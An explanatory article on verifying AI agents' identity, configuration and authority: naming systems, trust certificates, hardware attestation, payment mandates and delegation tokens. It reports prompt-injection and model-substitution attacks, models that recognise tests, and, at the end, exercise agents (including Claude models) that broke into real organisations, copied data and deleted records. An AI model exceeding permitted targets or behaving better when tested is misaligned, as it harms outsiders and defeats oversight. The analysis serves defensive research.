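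In Sine's example, a supplier buys the agent that a customer uses to choose between suppliers, keeps the same software and domain name, and nudges the agent to recommend the supplier's products. If the domain moves to a new owner, ANS can detect this in several ways, including through the domain's registration records and a fresh check of who controls it. But if the supplier buys the whole company that runs the agent, the domain and the registry account can stay unchanged. The nudge could be one sentence in the agent's instructions. The new owner is supposed to declare that change as a new version but has a strong incentive not to.

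The project has become less dependent on GoDaddy. On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, took on ANS as one of its projects. A technical steering committee now runs it, and eleven organisations support it. The specification now consists of seven documents. The Linux Foundation called it "formalized" in its announcement, but the project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the published specifications as drafts under active development.

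The early uses that the Linux Foundation highlights are in directories. The Agent Directory Service from AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, can verify ANS identities, and a search tool called ANS Finder follows a separate standard for finding agents. Directories are a fairly low-risk place to start, because a wrong entry does not necessarily cause a large financial loss. The website also makes a narrower claim than GoDaddy's headline: "ANS establishes identity. Applications still decide what a peer may do."

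## Certificates that vouch for an agent's configuration or conduct

An ANS name includes a software version, but the operator chooses the version number and nobody checks the program it refers to. Other proposals are meant to establish more about the agent itself by putting a trust rating in its certificate, having an outside body test it, or collecting technical evidence of which model, tools and instructions are running.

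Claims about an agent's configuration or conduct become outdated faster than names do. The name fetcher.example keeps its meaning until the domain changes owners, but a claim about how Fetcher's agent behaves can become false when somebody edits one sentence of its instructions.

### Trust levels and trust scores

Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI, a London company, has proposed two ways to put ratings in X.509 certificates, the format that websites already use. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit, and no IETF working group has adopted either.

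*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026), a July draft that expires in January 2027, gives each agent a trust level from 0 to 4.

| Level | What the agent may do | Basis for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Unknown | Read and monitor | A certificate, but no verified relationship |
| 1, Registered | Also search, summarise and notify | Registration with a platform and a verified identity |
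| 2, Verified | Also create, update and execute | Further checks, which may include sanctions screening |
| 3, Trusted | Also pay, transfer and purchase | The owner's explicit authorisation |
| 4, Critical | Also deploy, delete and make large payments | Authorisation for such actions, with human approval before each one |

The certificate also lists the agent's capabilities, such as "read_data" or "pay". The platform that manages the agent applies for the certificate. The CA must check that the platform is acting for the owner and that the owner controls the domain. It should also verify the owner's identity. The CA doesn't have to check that the listed capabilities are accurate, and Sharif specifies no test of the agent for it to run.

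These levels measure permission more than trustworthiness. An owner decides whether its agent may spend money, so the claim is credible, and a shop could use it to refuse orders from an agent that lacks "pay". But a fraudster can also authorise its own agent to pay. Sharif marks the new fields as non-critical, so if a shop's software doesn't recognise them, it accepts the certificate and ignores the limits. A long-running agent's certificate can last 365 days, and the owner might change almost everything about the agent in that time.

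Sharif posted an earlier draft, *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)*, in April 2026, with an expiry date of 10 October. The draft uses a score from 0 to 100, and the issuer calculates an agent's first score from five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Strength of the attestation (evidence about the agent's set-up) | 30 |
| The organisation's reputation | 20 |
| The agent's history | 20 |
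| Information about the model's origin | 15 |
| Evidence about the code | 15 |

An agent with no history can therefore start at 80, the minimum for the top tier, which covers financial and production systems. The score then falls, typically by 2 points an hour, unless relying parties report good behaviour. A successful operation adds between 0.5 and 2 points, a policy violation subtracts 10 to 25, and a security incident resets the score to zero. Certificates expire after an hour by default, which does much more to stop someone with a stolen key than the loss of 2 points.

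Sharif suggests three safeguards against people inflating scores: a limit of ten reports an hour about an agent from any one relying party, a maximum of 15 points from any one party, and an alert if a score rises by more than 20 points in a day. Two colluding shops could still raise an agent's score from 60 back to an earlier 80 within an hour if each reported five successes worth 2 points apiece.

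Even honest reports would be hard to interpret. A fraudulent order looks like a success until the cardholder disputes it, and a company that copies a shop's catalogue may never cause a failed request. To assign a score that predicted conduct, the issuer would have to know whether the agent was still running the same software and how transactions turned out weeks later, including at shops that don't report to the issuer. Sharif compares the score to a credit score, which lenders can check against later defaults. But the draft doesn't state how often agents with a score of 75 will misbehave, so that score can't be checked against outcomes.

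The organisation that operates the agents also runs the certificate authority (CA) that scores them. In the draft's example certificate, CyberSecAI's CA gives a CyberSecAI payment agent a score of 75 and is named as the body that verified the agent's capabilities. A shop may subtract points from another organisation's scores or insist on an outside auditor, but it then has to decide how much it trusts the issuer or the auditor, and the certificate can't provide that judgement.

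### Properties an outsider could certify

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses certificates that make specific claims about an agent instead of giving it an overall rating. A certificate might list the tools an agent can use, how capable it is, how much it may do without human approval, or how it handles sensitive information. The claims could come from a user, the operator or a third-party auditor. Each claim would apply to one instance of an agent, because two instances can have different tools and memories.

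An auditor could establish some of these properties much more easily than others. An auditor can inspect an agent's list of tools, though the list becomes wrong as soon as somebody adds one. Records can show that a person approved each purchase, but not that the person read the details first. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet put useful bounds on how likely an agent is to ever break a safety rule. They argue that certificates should contain only what an issuer can feasibly know. Sometimes a customer can skip the certificate and check the result, for example by running tests on code an agent has written.

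Certifying an exact version of an agent is one way to deal with stale claims. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "Trust Certificate" that becomes invalid if anyone changes the agent's code, its model version or the formal description of the business it works in. To qualify, an agent must score at least 0.95 for completeness under every applicable set of regulations, which no agent in the pilot study achieved. Somebody must also notice a change before the certificate can be invalidated, and the operator may not want it noticed.

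### Testing the agent and notarising its answers

In *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an issuer first tests the agent by sending it a fresh prompt and checking the reply for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the model. The issuer also tries each of the agent's claimed tools and runs benchmarks, and it can include the scores in the credential.

An agent that wants to work with this one checks its credential and then sets it a small task, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing a hash. It can also ask for a hash of their conversation to check whether this agent has lost track of it. In experiments, the whole exchange took about 13.5 seconds, nearly half of it spent authenticating the agent's identity, mainly through blockchain lookups. Throughput rose from 0.07 authentications a second with one pair of agents to 3.25 with 50 pairs. Registering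 an identity took another 15.37 seconds and would cost about $0.88. These delays might be acceptable before a long collaboration, but they are too long for a brief task such as loading a price page.

Xu and colleagues assume that issuers are honest. Even with an honest issuer, the operator could replace the certified model after the test, because almost any competent model could complete the small task. An agent could also pass the watermark test by forwarding the prompt to the model it claims to use. The conversation check catches accidents well, such as a reset that erased the agent's memory, but it is weaker against a dishonest agent. Such an agent has its own signing key and a copy of the conversation, so it can hash the copy correctly while following other instructions.

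*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses the threat from an agent's host, meaning whoever controls the computers it runs on. It reports that developers have impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. In the proposed system, a public document lists the agent's model and tools and explains how to verify each one. When the agent calls a model over the internet, a notary helps set up the encrypted connection, so the host can't complete it alone. The notary can't read the messages, but it signs a commitment to them. The host can then reveal the model's answer and prove it came from the provider's server, while hiding secrets such as its password for the service.

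Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that attaches such proofs to its decisions. Each decision took 5.8 seconds on average. In their wider tests, notarising the first message of a conversation usually added 15% to 80% to the response time. By the 32nd message, a notarised response took roughly two to eight times as long as an ordinary one.

Anyone checking the proof must still trust the provider to have run the model it names. The host also chooses which outputs to publish, and can delay them or replay old ones. Suppose an agent recommends buying a certain token on 10% of its runs. If the host runs it 20 times, the probability of getting at least one "buy" is

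$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

The host could publish that answer with a valid proof and discard the rest. The published answer would be authentic, but it would misrepresent what the agent usually recommends.

### One request under Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, have a receiving organisation check the caller's set-up on every request. Suppose Fetcher's agent asks the shop's agent for a price, and both companies use the software that Nguyen and Husain released:

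1. In advance, Fetcher and the shop each set up a CA for their own agents and exchange the CAs' public keys. Neither CA may vouch for the other company's agents.
2. Fetcher's CA signs an identity token for the agent. The token records the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions.
3. The agent signs its request and attaches the token. The computer it runs on adds a signed report of the model, tools and prompt hash in use at that moment.
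4. The shop's software checks the signature, the token's issuer and expiry date, and whether the shop has revoked the agent or its organisation.
5. It compares the report with the token and refuses the request if they differ, before the shop's own model sees it.

If the check succeeds, the shop has evidence that the agent is running the set-up Fetcher approved. This helps detect an intruder's edits to the prompt or a contractor's quiet substitution of a cheaper model. Fetcher could still approve a prompt with instructions to copy the shop's whole catalogue. The shop can't read those instructions because it sees only a hash of the prompt.

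Nguyen and Husain tested 14 kinds of attack in a simulation, using agents built on five models. With all the checks on, the average share of attempts stopped rose from 43% to 84%, though the effect depended heavily on the attack. Some of the values behind those averages are inferred, but the 11 attacks measured at every stage show a similar rise, from 40% to 80%. The checks added about 174 microseconds per request and didn't noticeably affect ordinary tasks.

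| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting another model | 0% | 100% |
| Editing the agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool with a poisoned version | 79% | 100% |
| Hiding an instruction in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |
| Combining private records from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The simulation's perfect results are less impressive than they look because it ran entirely in one process, where no dishonest computer could send a false report. It also checked the set-up of the agent that received a request, not the agent that sent it. The released software can check the sender, but the published results don't come from it. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the software can't detect a false report from a compromised host.

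Special hardware can make reports much harder to fake. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run an agent in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads. It later signs that hash together with a hash of the program's input and output, using a key that the chip maker or cloud company vouches for. Anyone with the program's public source code can compute the expected hash and compare it with the signed one. In the researchers' tests, the method exposed every change they made to the program, the signed statement or the agent's answer.

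Jin and colleagues used the technique to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a guardrail, a filter meant to block unsafe content. But the guardrail caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test data. Because its code is public, a malicious developer could also practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that the proof should not be "interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". Otsuka and colleagues note more generally that the hardware runs whatever code it is given, as written.

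### Proving that a tested configuration is running

These systems are more useful together. Suppose an independent laboratory reads Fetcher's prompt, tests the agent with that exact prompt, model and set of tools, and signs the results together with a hash of each component. If trusted hardware then shows the shop that the same components are producing the request, the laboratory's results apply to the agent the shop is dealing with. Jin and colleagues cite an existing system, attestable audits, that similarly links a model to the audits it has passed.

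This would be evidence about behaviour, because agents with different configurations behave so differently. In Nguyen and Husain's experiment, agents built on two of the models never resisted the instruction hidden in data, while agents built on another resisted it 93% of the time. A shop that knew which model an agent uses could judge that risk far better than if it knew only the average of about 50%.

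Suppose the laboratory gives the agent $n$ representative tasks and sees no harmful action. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tasks with no harmful actions, the laboratory could certify that Fetcher's rate of harmful actions is below about 0.1%. This is useful, but an agent that does a million tasks a day could still take up to 1,000 harmful actions daily. The laboratory wouldn't need to know anything about Fetcher's motives, though its result would hold only for tasks like the ones it tested.

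### New inputs and later changes

Customers will give the agent tasks that the laboratory didn't think of. Suppose 1% of real tasks are of an untested kind, and the agent causes harm in 10% of those. They alone add 0.1 percentage points to the overall harm rate, which could bring it to about twice the certified maximum of 0.1%. An attacker could send the agent only inputs of the untested kind, and 10% of those would cause harm, which is 100 times the certified maximum.

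The configuration can also change in ways that the hash doesn't cover. Agent Trust Infrastructure checks the model, tools and prompt, but an agent may keep a memory that influences what it does next. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent in trusted hardware can still silently acquire new tools, and proposes including a hash of its skills in its certificate. A provider might update a model without changing its name. Under a strict rule, every such change would invalidate the certificate and require new tests. If the operator updates the agent daily, the laboratory would have to automate the tests or certify a range of configurations, which weakens the link between the test and the running agent.

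Even an accurate list of an agent's tools may not show what the tools can do together. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls this the composition problem. If one approved tool reads customer records and another sends email, the agent could use both to send the records to a stranger. The laboratory would have to test combinations of tools, and 20 tools already make 190 pairs.

A more direct approach is to monitor what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system that certifies whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer fit rules derived from its authorised job. AEGIS can catch a change in behaviour whatever the cause, but somebody has to define the job precisely enough for a violation to be recognised. In Nguyen and Husain's experiment, the agents that combined private records from two offices did what a legitimate task might require. The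 software could only flag the request for a person to review. A shop would have the same difficulty with an agent that reads its price pages for a competitor.

### Models that recognise a test

Attestation can stop an operator from using a better-behaved model for the laboratory's test than for customers, but it can't prevent the same model from behaving better during the test, because the configuration is identical in both situations.

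Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed-source models, the newest one did best. The study did not measure whether models act on the difference.

Evidence on the second question is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested also changed its safety-related behaviour, by amounts and in directions that varied between models. It also cites a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models that found at most small effects on their answers. A laboratory would therefore have to investigate this for each model it is asked to certify, and might conclude that it can't certify some of them.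 *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### Issuers paid by the operators they rate

A certifier that turns down a paying customer loses the fee. Fetcher would probably pay for its own certificate, while the shops that rely on the certificate would pay nothing. Chan and colleagues describe the case of TRUSTe, now TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy practices. It often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to make, and one study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

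A seal can have this effect if dishonest companies are keener to buy it. Suppose 10% of operators are dishonest, 80% of the dishonest ones buy a seal, and only 30% of the honest ones bother. If the certifier checks nothing, then

$$P(\text{dishonest}\mid\text{seal})=\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.3}\approx 23\%$$

Among operators without a seal, only about 3% are dishonest. A shop that preferred certified agents would do worse than one that avoided them. With these numbers, real checks would reverse this only if the certifier rejected more than 62.5% of dishonest applicants. At exactly 62.5%, the two groups would be equally trustworthy.

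Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose their methods. Punishing a careless certifier would still be harder than punishing a careless CA. Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 were plainly wrong, and the log entries proved it. But if a highly rated agent commits fraud, the certifier can reply that it never promised perfection.

Certifiers would be easier to hold to account if they stated a rate. Suppose one certified that at most 1% of an agent's orders end in a dispute, and the true figure was 2%. Roughly 800 orders with known outcomes would usually be enough to expose the error. Most shops would see fewer orders than that from one agent, so they would have to pool their records.

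## Delegation tokens and payment mandates as proof of what a user authorised

A shop about to charge Ana's card may care more about whether she agreed to the purchase than about an agent's test results. Delegation credentials address this by having the user sign a statement that gives an agent certain permissions. The shop checks this statement before accepting an order.

A signature is good evidence of what a user authorised. Ana decides what her agent may do, so if she says it may spend $300, it may, just as a principal in the 1992 logic can appoint a spokesman by saying so. It is harder to record the permission accurately and to deal with what an agent does within it.

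### Agents that log in as their users

The easiest way to let an agent act for Ana is to give it her password, or to run it in a browser where she is already logged in, as Comet does. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that agents often act indistinguishably from their users. The shop's records then show only Ana, so if the wrong espresso machine arrives, nobody can tell from the order history whether she or her agent bought it.

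The agent can also do anything Ana can, including change her delivery address or close her account. To end its access, she may have to change her password and log in again everywhere else.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as a doctor and gives it access to every record. One record is a specialist's video, which the agent can't process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had identified its visitor as a text-only agent, it could have asked a person to review the video.

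### A token with two names

South and colleagues propose "authenticated delegation", which lets a service verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the necessary permissions. They build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that handles logins:

1. Ana logs in with an identity provider, which issues an ID token about her.
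2. She registers her agent with the provider. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can list its limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and contains the agent's permissions and an expiry date.
4. The service checks the tokens with the provider before it gives the agent access.

The proof is only as strong as the login in the first step. South and colleagues would allow a link to either an email account or a more robust digital identity.

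An existing IETF standard, OAuth token exchange, can produce a similar result. The agent sends an authorisation server one token that represents Ana and another that represents itself, and asks for a new token to use at a particular service. If the server's policy allows it, the server signs and returns a token with contents like these:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "https://fetcher.example/agent-42" },
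  "aud": "https://shop.example",
  "scope": "basket.write",
  "exp": 1796119200
}
```

The "sub" field names Ana, the subject, and "act" names the agent acting for her. The token works only at shop.example, only for changing a basket, and only until 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. The shop can record both names, and Ana can withdraw the agent's access without changing her password. The standard lets a server leave out "act", in which case the shop again sees only Ana.

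The authorisation server signs this token, so the shop relies on the server to confirm that Ana agreed. In the proposal by South and colleagues, Ana signs the delegation token herself.

Neither kind of token reveals the agent's purpose. South and colleagues claim too much when they write that mutual authentication "ensures that agents can trust each other's intentions, capabilities, and authority". In their example, a hospital's agent sends claims to an insurer's agent. Authentication would stop an impostor from filing claims as the hospital, but it would not stop the hospital itself from inflating its claims.

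### Turning a request into limits

A user would rather write "don't touch anything sensitive" than a list of permitted files. South and colleagues consider such instructions too ambiguous to be the only safeguard, because two readers, or two models, may disagree about what is sensitive. They recommend basing security on explicit limits on which resources an agent can reach. Ordinary software can enforce these even after someone has tricked the agent.

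A language model can help write these rules. In one example, a user lets an agent work on folders about "projectAlpha" but not on financial ones. A model turns this instruction into a formal rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023", and the user corrects or approves the rule. South and colleagues leave open how reliably models can translate such instructions.

The user's review is also a weak point. South expects people to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and to approve many of them by reflex. The signature on a permission is valid even if the user never read it. An agent that asks less often needs broader permission in advance, which gives it more room to do harm.

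### Buying a $300 espresso machine

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, calls signed permissions "mandates". A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. An "open" mandate contains the user's limits, and a "closed" one authorises a specific purchase.

Suppose Ana tells Fetcher's agent, "Buy me a quiet espresso machine for under $300 this week," and then goes to work. Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase might run like this:

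1. The agent finds two suitable models, the Alto and the Brio, at two shops. It drafts an open Checkout Mandate for one machine of either model from either shop. It also drafts an open Payment Mandate with a maximum of $300, Ana's card and a one-week expiry. Both mandates contain the agent's public key.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen whose software may not rely on a language model, shows Ana the limits. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
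3. Two days later, shop.example offers the Alto for $279.99. The shop signs a checkout that lists the item and the price.
4. The agent prepares closed mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own private key. A hash of the shop's checkout ties both mandates to this order.
5. The company that holds Ana's card details checks the payment against her limits and issues a payment token for it.
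6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop compares the order with Ana's list and with the checkout it signed, then requests payment.
7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this order. The processor and the shop return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as "a potential attacker" and requires everyone to run these checks in ordinary code, not a language model. A shop that can't tell whether an order fits the mandate can ask Ana to return and approve it.

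### Wrong purchases that pass every check

| What goes wrong | Do the checks stop it? |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses a machine that costs $340 | Yes, the price is above the maximum |
| The agent orders two Altos | Yes, the mandate allows one machine |
| The agent orders from a third shop | Yes, the shop isn't on the list |
| The shop raises the price after signing the checkout | Yes, the hash no longer matches |
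| A thief copies Ana's open mandates but not the agent's key | Yes, the thief can't sign the closed mandates |
| A planted instruction makes the agent buy a $299 Brio when the Alto costs $219 | No, either purchase is within the limits |
| The agent lists a noisy machine by mistake and Ana approves the list | No, the machine is on the list |
| A hijacked agent has the Alto delivered to a stranger | No, if the mandate contains only AP2's standard limits |

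The last case arises because AP2 defines two limits for an open Checkout Mandate, the permitted shops and the permitted items, and neither covers the delivery address. Developers can add new kinds of limit, and a shop or bank might catch a strange address with its ordinary fraud checks.

The shop also has a conflict of interest, because it checks the item list and earns money from the sale. If it skipped the check and sold Ana something else for less than $300, the payment companies could still approve the payment, since they see only a hash of the order. In a dispute, anyone with both the mandate and the checkout could show that the two didn't match.

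Even so, a mandate is far safer than a card number in an agent's prompt, because it caps Ana's loss on one purchase at $300. If one such mandate in a thousand failed completely, the average loss would be at most 30 cents per mandate.

The cap is harder to enforce over several purchases. A hijacked agent might present the same open mandates to two shops at once and spend $559.98. AP2 forbids this, but a hijacked agent may not obey, so whoever issues the payment tokens has to track which mandates the agent has already used. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, points out that even a tracked limit can fail if two requests read the same balance at the same time. It proposes reserving the money before authorising the payment.

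PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with a grocery budget of $300 a month. The agent's first three purchases stay within the budget, but a fourth could exceed it even though the credential is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2 can express a monthly budget, but whoever enforces it needs a record of earlier purchases.

### What payment companies mean by "intent"

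AP2's documentation promises "non-repudiable proof of intent", and Mastercard calls its own framework Verifiable Intent. Both use "intent" to mean an instruction that a user approved and a computer recorded, which is separate from the goal the agent pursues. In the case of the $299 Brio, the agent's mandates were all valid even though it was following an attacker's instruction.

The record may not match what Ana wanted. She asked for a quiet machine, but AP2 has no standard limit for noise, so only the agent's choice of models reflects that request. The agent also drafts its own limits. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what its user wants, and relies on Ana to notice mistakes on the approval screen. A hijacked agent could draft a mandate with a higher maximum, and she might approve it without reading it.

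Ana may not have signed the mandate herself, either. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign with its own key after the user approves. The shop then has only Fetcher's word that Ana agreed, which would be a poor basis for settling a dispute between Ana and Fetcher.

### Where the payment protocols stood in late 2026

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group best known for its work on replacing passwords, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent. The two companies developed Verifiable Intent together and designed it to work with AP2. The donations did not make either one a FIDO standard, and FIDO's payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will develop both further. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, observed that Google's donation also helps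 it stay deeply involved in the field.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, focuses more on recognising the agent. It builds on the signed web requests of Web Bot Auth, and a label in the signature distinguishes an agent that is browsing from one that is ready to pay. The agent applies this label itself, so it is only the agent's declaration of what it is doing.

The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports a joint "Know-Your-Agent" initiative, launched in September, to help card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted agents. Each company would keep its own risk controls.

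EMVCo (2026), the body responsible for the technical specifications for chip cards, published a draft framework on 1 September that addresses budgets lasting for months. Its proposed "Intent Services" would let shops, banks and other participants register a consumer's instructions and look them up before, during and after a payment. This could catch the fourth grocery purchase. EMVCo presents the framework as a complement to Verifiable Intent and took comments until 30 September.

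PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, says it is unresolved who or what is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone would confirm it.

### When one agent hires another

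Suppose Fetcher's agent asks another company's agent to complete the purchase. AP2 version 0.2 does not cover this kind of handover. OAuth token exchange can represent it by placing one "act" field inside another:

```
"sub": "ana",
"act": { "sub": "https://payer.example",
         "act": { "sub": "https://fetcher.example" } }
```

The outer name is the agent now making the request, and the inner one is the agent that came before it. Under the standard, the inner name is only a record of history, and services are not to use it to decide access. Ana's name and the history survive only if each server along the way copies them into the next token. If the payment agent uses its own account instead, the shop's records trace the request only as far as payer.example.

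Permissions can also widen along a chain. Ana might let Fetcher's agent see only her calendar, but if Fetcher gives the second agent a key to its whole platform, that agent can reach much more. Macaroons, a kind of token that several recent proposals use or resemble, prevent this with a chain of hashes. The service that issues the token has a secret key $k$ and computes

$$s_0=H_k(\text{token name})$$

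where $H_k$ is a hash that nobody can compute without $k$. To add a restriction $c_1$, such as "calendar only", the holder uses $s_0$ as the key for the next hash:

$$s_1=H_{s_0}(c_1)$$

The holder passes on the token name, $c_1$ and $s_1$, but not $s_0$. The second agent can add another restriction by using $s_1$ as a key. It can't remove "calendar only", because it would need $s_0$, which it can't work out from $s_1$. The service knows $k$, so it can recompute the chain and check that every restriction is still there.

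Limiting each subagent to its parent's permissions doesn't limit their total spending. If Fetcher's agent has permission to spend $300 and passes the same permission to three subagents, each stays within the parent's limit, but together they could spend $900. To prevent this, somebody has to keep one shared record of spending.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November, describe several approaches to these problems.

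| Approach | What it prevents | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CAPMAS, which uses macaroons | Subagents widening their permissions | A sensible choice of the first permissions, which may come from a language model |
| AIP, which ties authority to a specific call | An agent reusing its authority for another action | Services that verify the credentials |
| Bounded Agents, which keeps a shared history and budget | Overspending and forbidden combinations of actions | Adequate rules, and decisions made one at a time |
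| VERA, which records who authorised whom | Access continuing after every authorisation has ended | Up-to-date records of withdrawn permissions |

VERA deals with a subagent that works for several people. If Ana withdraws her permission but another customer has independently authorised the same subagent, it keeps the access that customer gave it.

Zhou and Zhang also warn that a restriction can lose its meaning between systems. For example, permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to send it to another company, but an agent does send it to one when it uses a hosted tool to summarise the document. A subagent may also carry on with a task after the main agent has changed its plan.

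### NIST's questions about delegation

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments on a possible project to demonstrate existing identity standards with agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf, how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how it could log its actions and intent in a tamper-proof way.

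With such a log, an investigator could compare an agent's stated intent with what it did.

Booth and colleagues limit the first project to agents inside organisations, where one employer can control both the agent and the systems it uses. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources, such as those that visit a shop, for possible later work. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference talk on 10 November, that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. The notice refers to the planned demonstration project.

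The IETF has also started to discuss the subject. At its San Francisco meeting, Flanagan attended an exploratory session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT).

### What a mandate reveals about its user

A detailed mandate is useful evidence because it reveals more than the payment record does. Suppose a user authorises an agent to book a consultation with whichever of three divorce lawyers has the earliest appointment, for up to $400. The payment record shows one appointment with one lawyer, while the mandate also shows the other two lawyers and the most the user was willing to pay.

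AP2 limits who sees this information. An open mandate can contain hashes in place of some details, and the agent reveals only the details that a particular check requires, so the lawyer who gets the booking needn't learn who the other two were. The $400 maximum goes to the companies that handle the payment, so the lawyer can't use it to set the fee. A law firm that processes its own payments would see the maximum, but only after signing the bill. It could still use the figure to set later fees.

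The card network receives a hash of the order instead of the order itself. Hashing the order alone wouldn't hide much, because the network could hash every likely order from a shop until one matched. AP2 therefore requires the shop to use a signature method that includes a random element. The hash covers the signature too, so the network can't find a match by guessing the order alone.

These protections are weaker when somebody needs the full record. A bank settling a dispute may have to see the order and the limits together, and AP2 doesn't set rules for how long companies keep such evidence. EMVCo's shared record would let several companies look up what a consumer had asked for, so the protection would depend largely on which details each company could retrieve. South and colleagues note a similar risk with a central identity provider, which can observe a user's activity across many services.

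Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let services connect a person's activities in different parts of life, such as looking for affordable housing and managing a medical condition. A service can recognise a visitor as an agent without learning who its user is, but the information exchanged to establish trust in the agent could still reveal the user's identity.

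## Identified operators whose agents still caused harm

A well-known company that means no harm can still lose control of its agents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its records and found that Claude had also entered other organisations' systems. In both cases the agents were taking cybersecurity tests. The companies and outside investigators have since published detailed accounts, so there is unusually good evidence about what the agents were trying to do.

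### What Claude disregarded

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all from exercises where a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret string. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It wasn't told which systems it was allowed to attack.

Anthropic has studied three of the incidents closely:

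- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company. The company had the same name as the fictional one, so the model assumed it was part of the exercise, copied user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into unrelated organisations' accounts. It stopped when it realised its mistake. In most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on, so the stop may have been luck.
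- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside computers installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that check new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a company's live database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real after only about 1% of its actions.

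Anthropic also reran the incident from several points after editing what the model saw.

| What Anthropic added | What Mythos 5 did next |
|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the systems were real | At one point, wrote that they might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before |
| A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
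| A reminder of the permitted targets, immediately before the action | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the same incidents.

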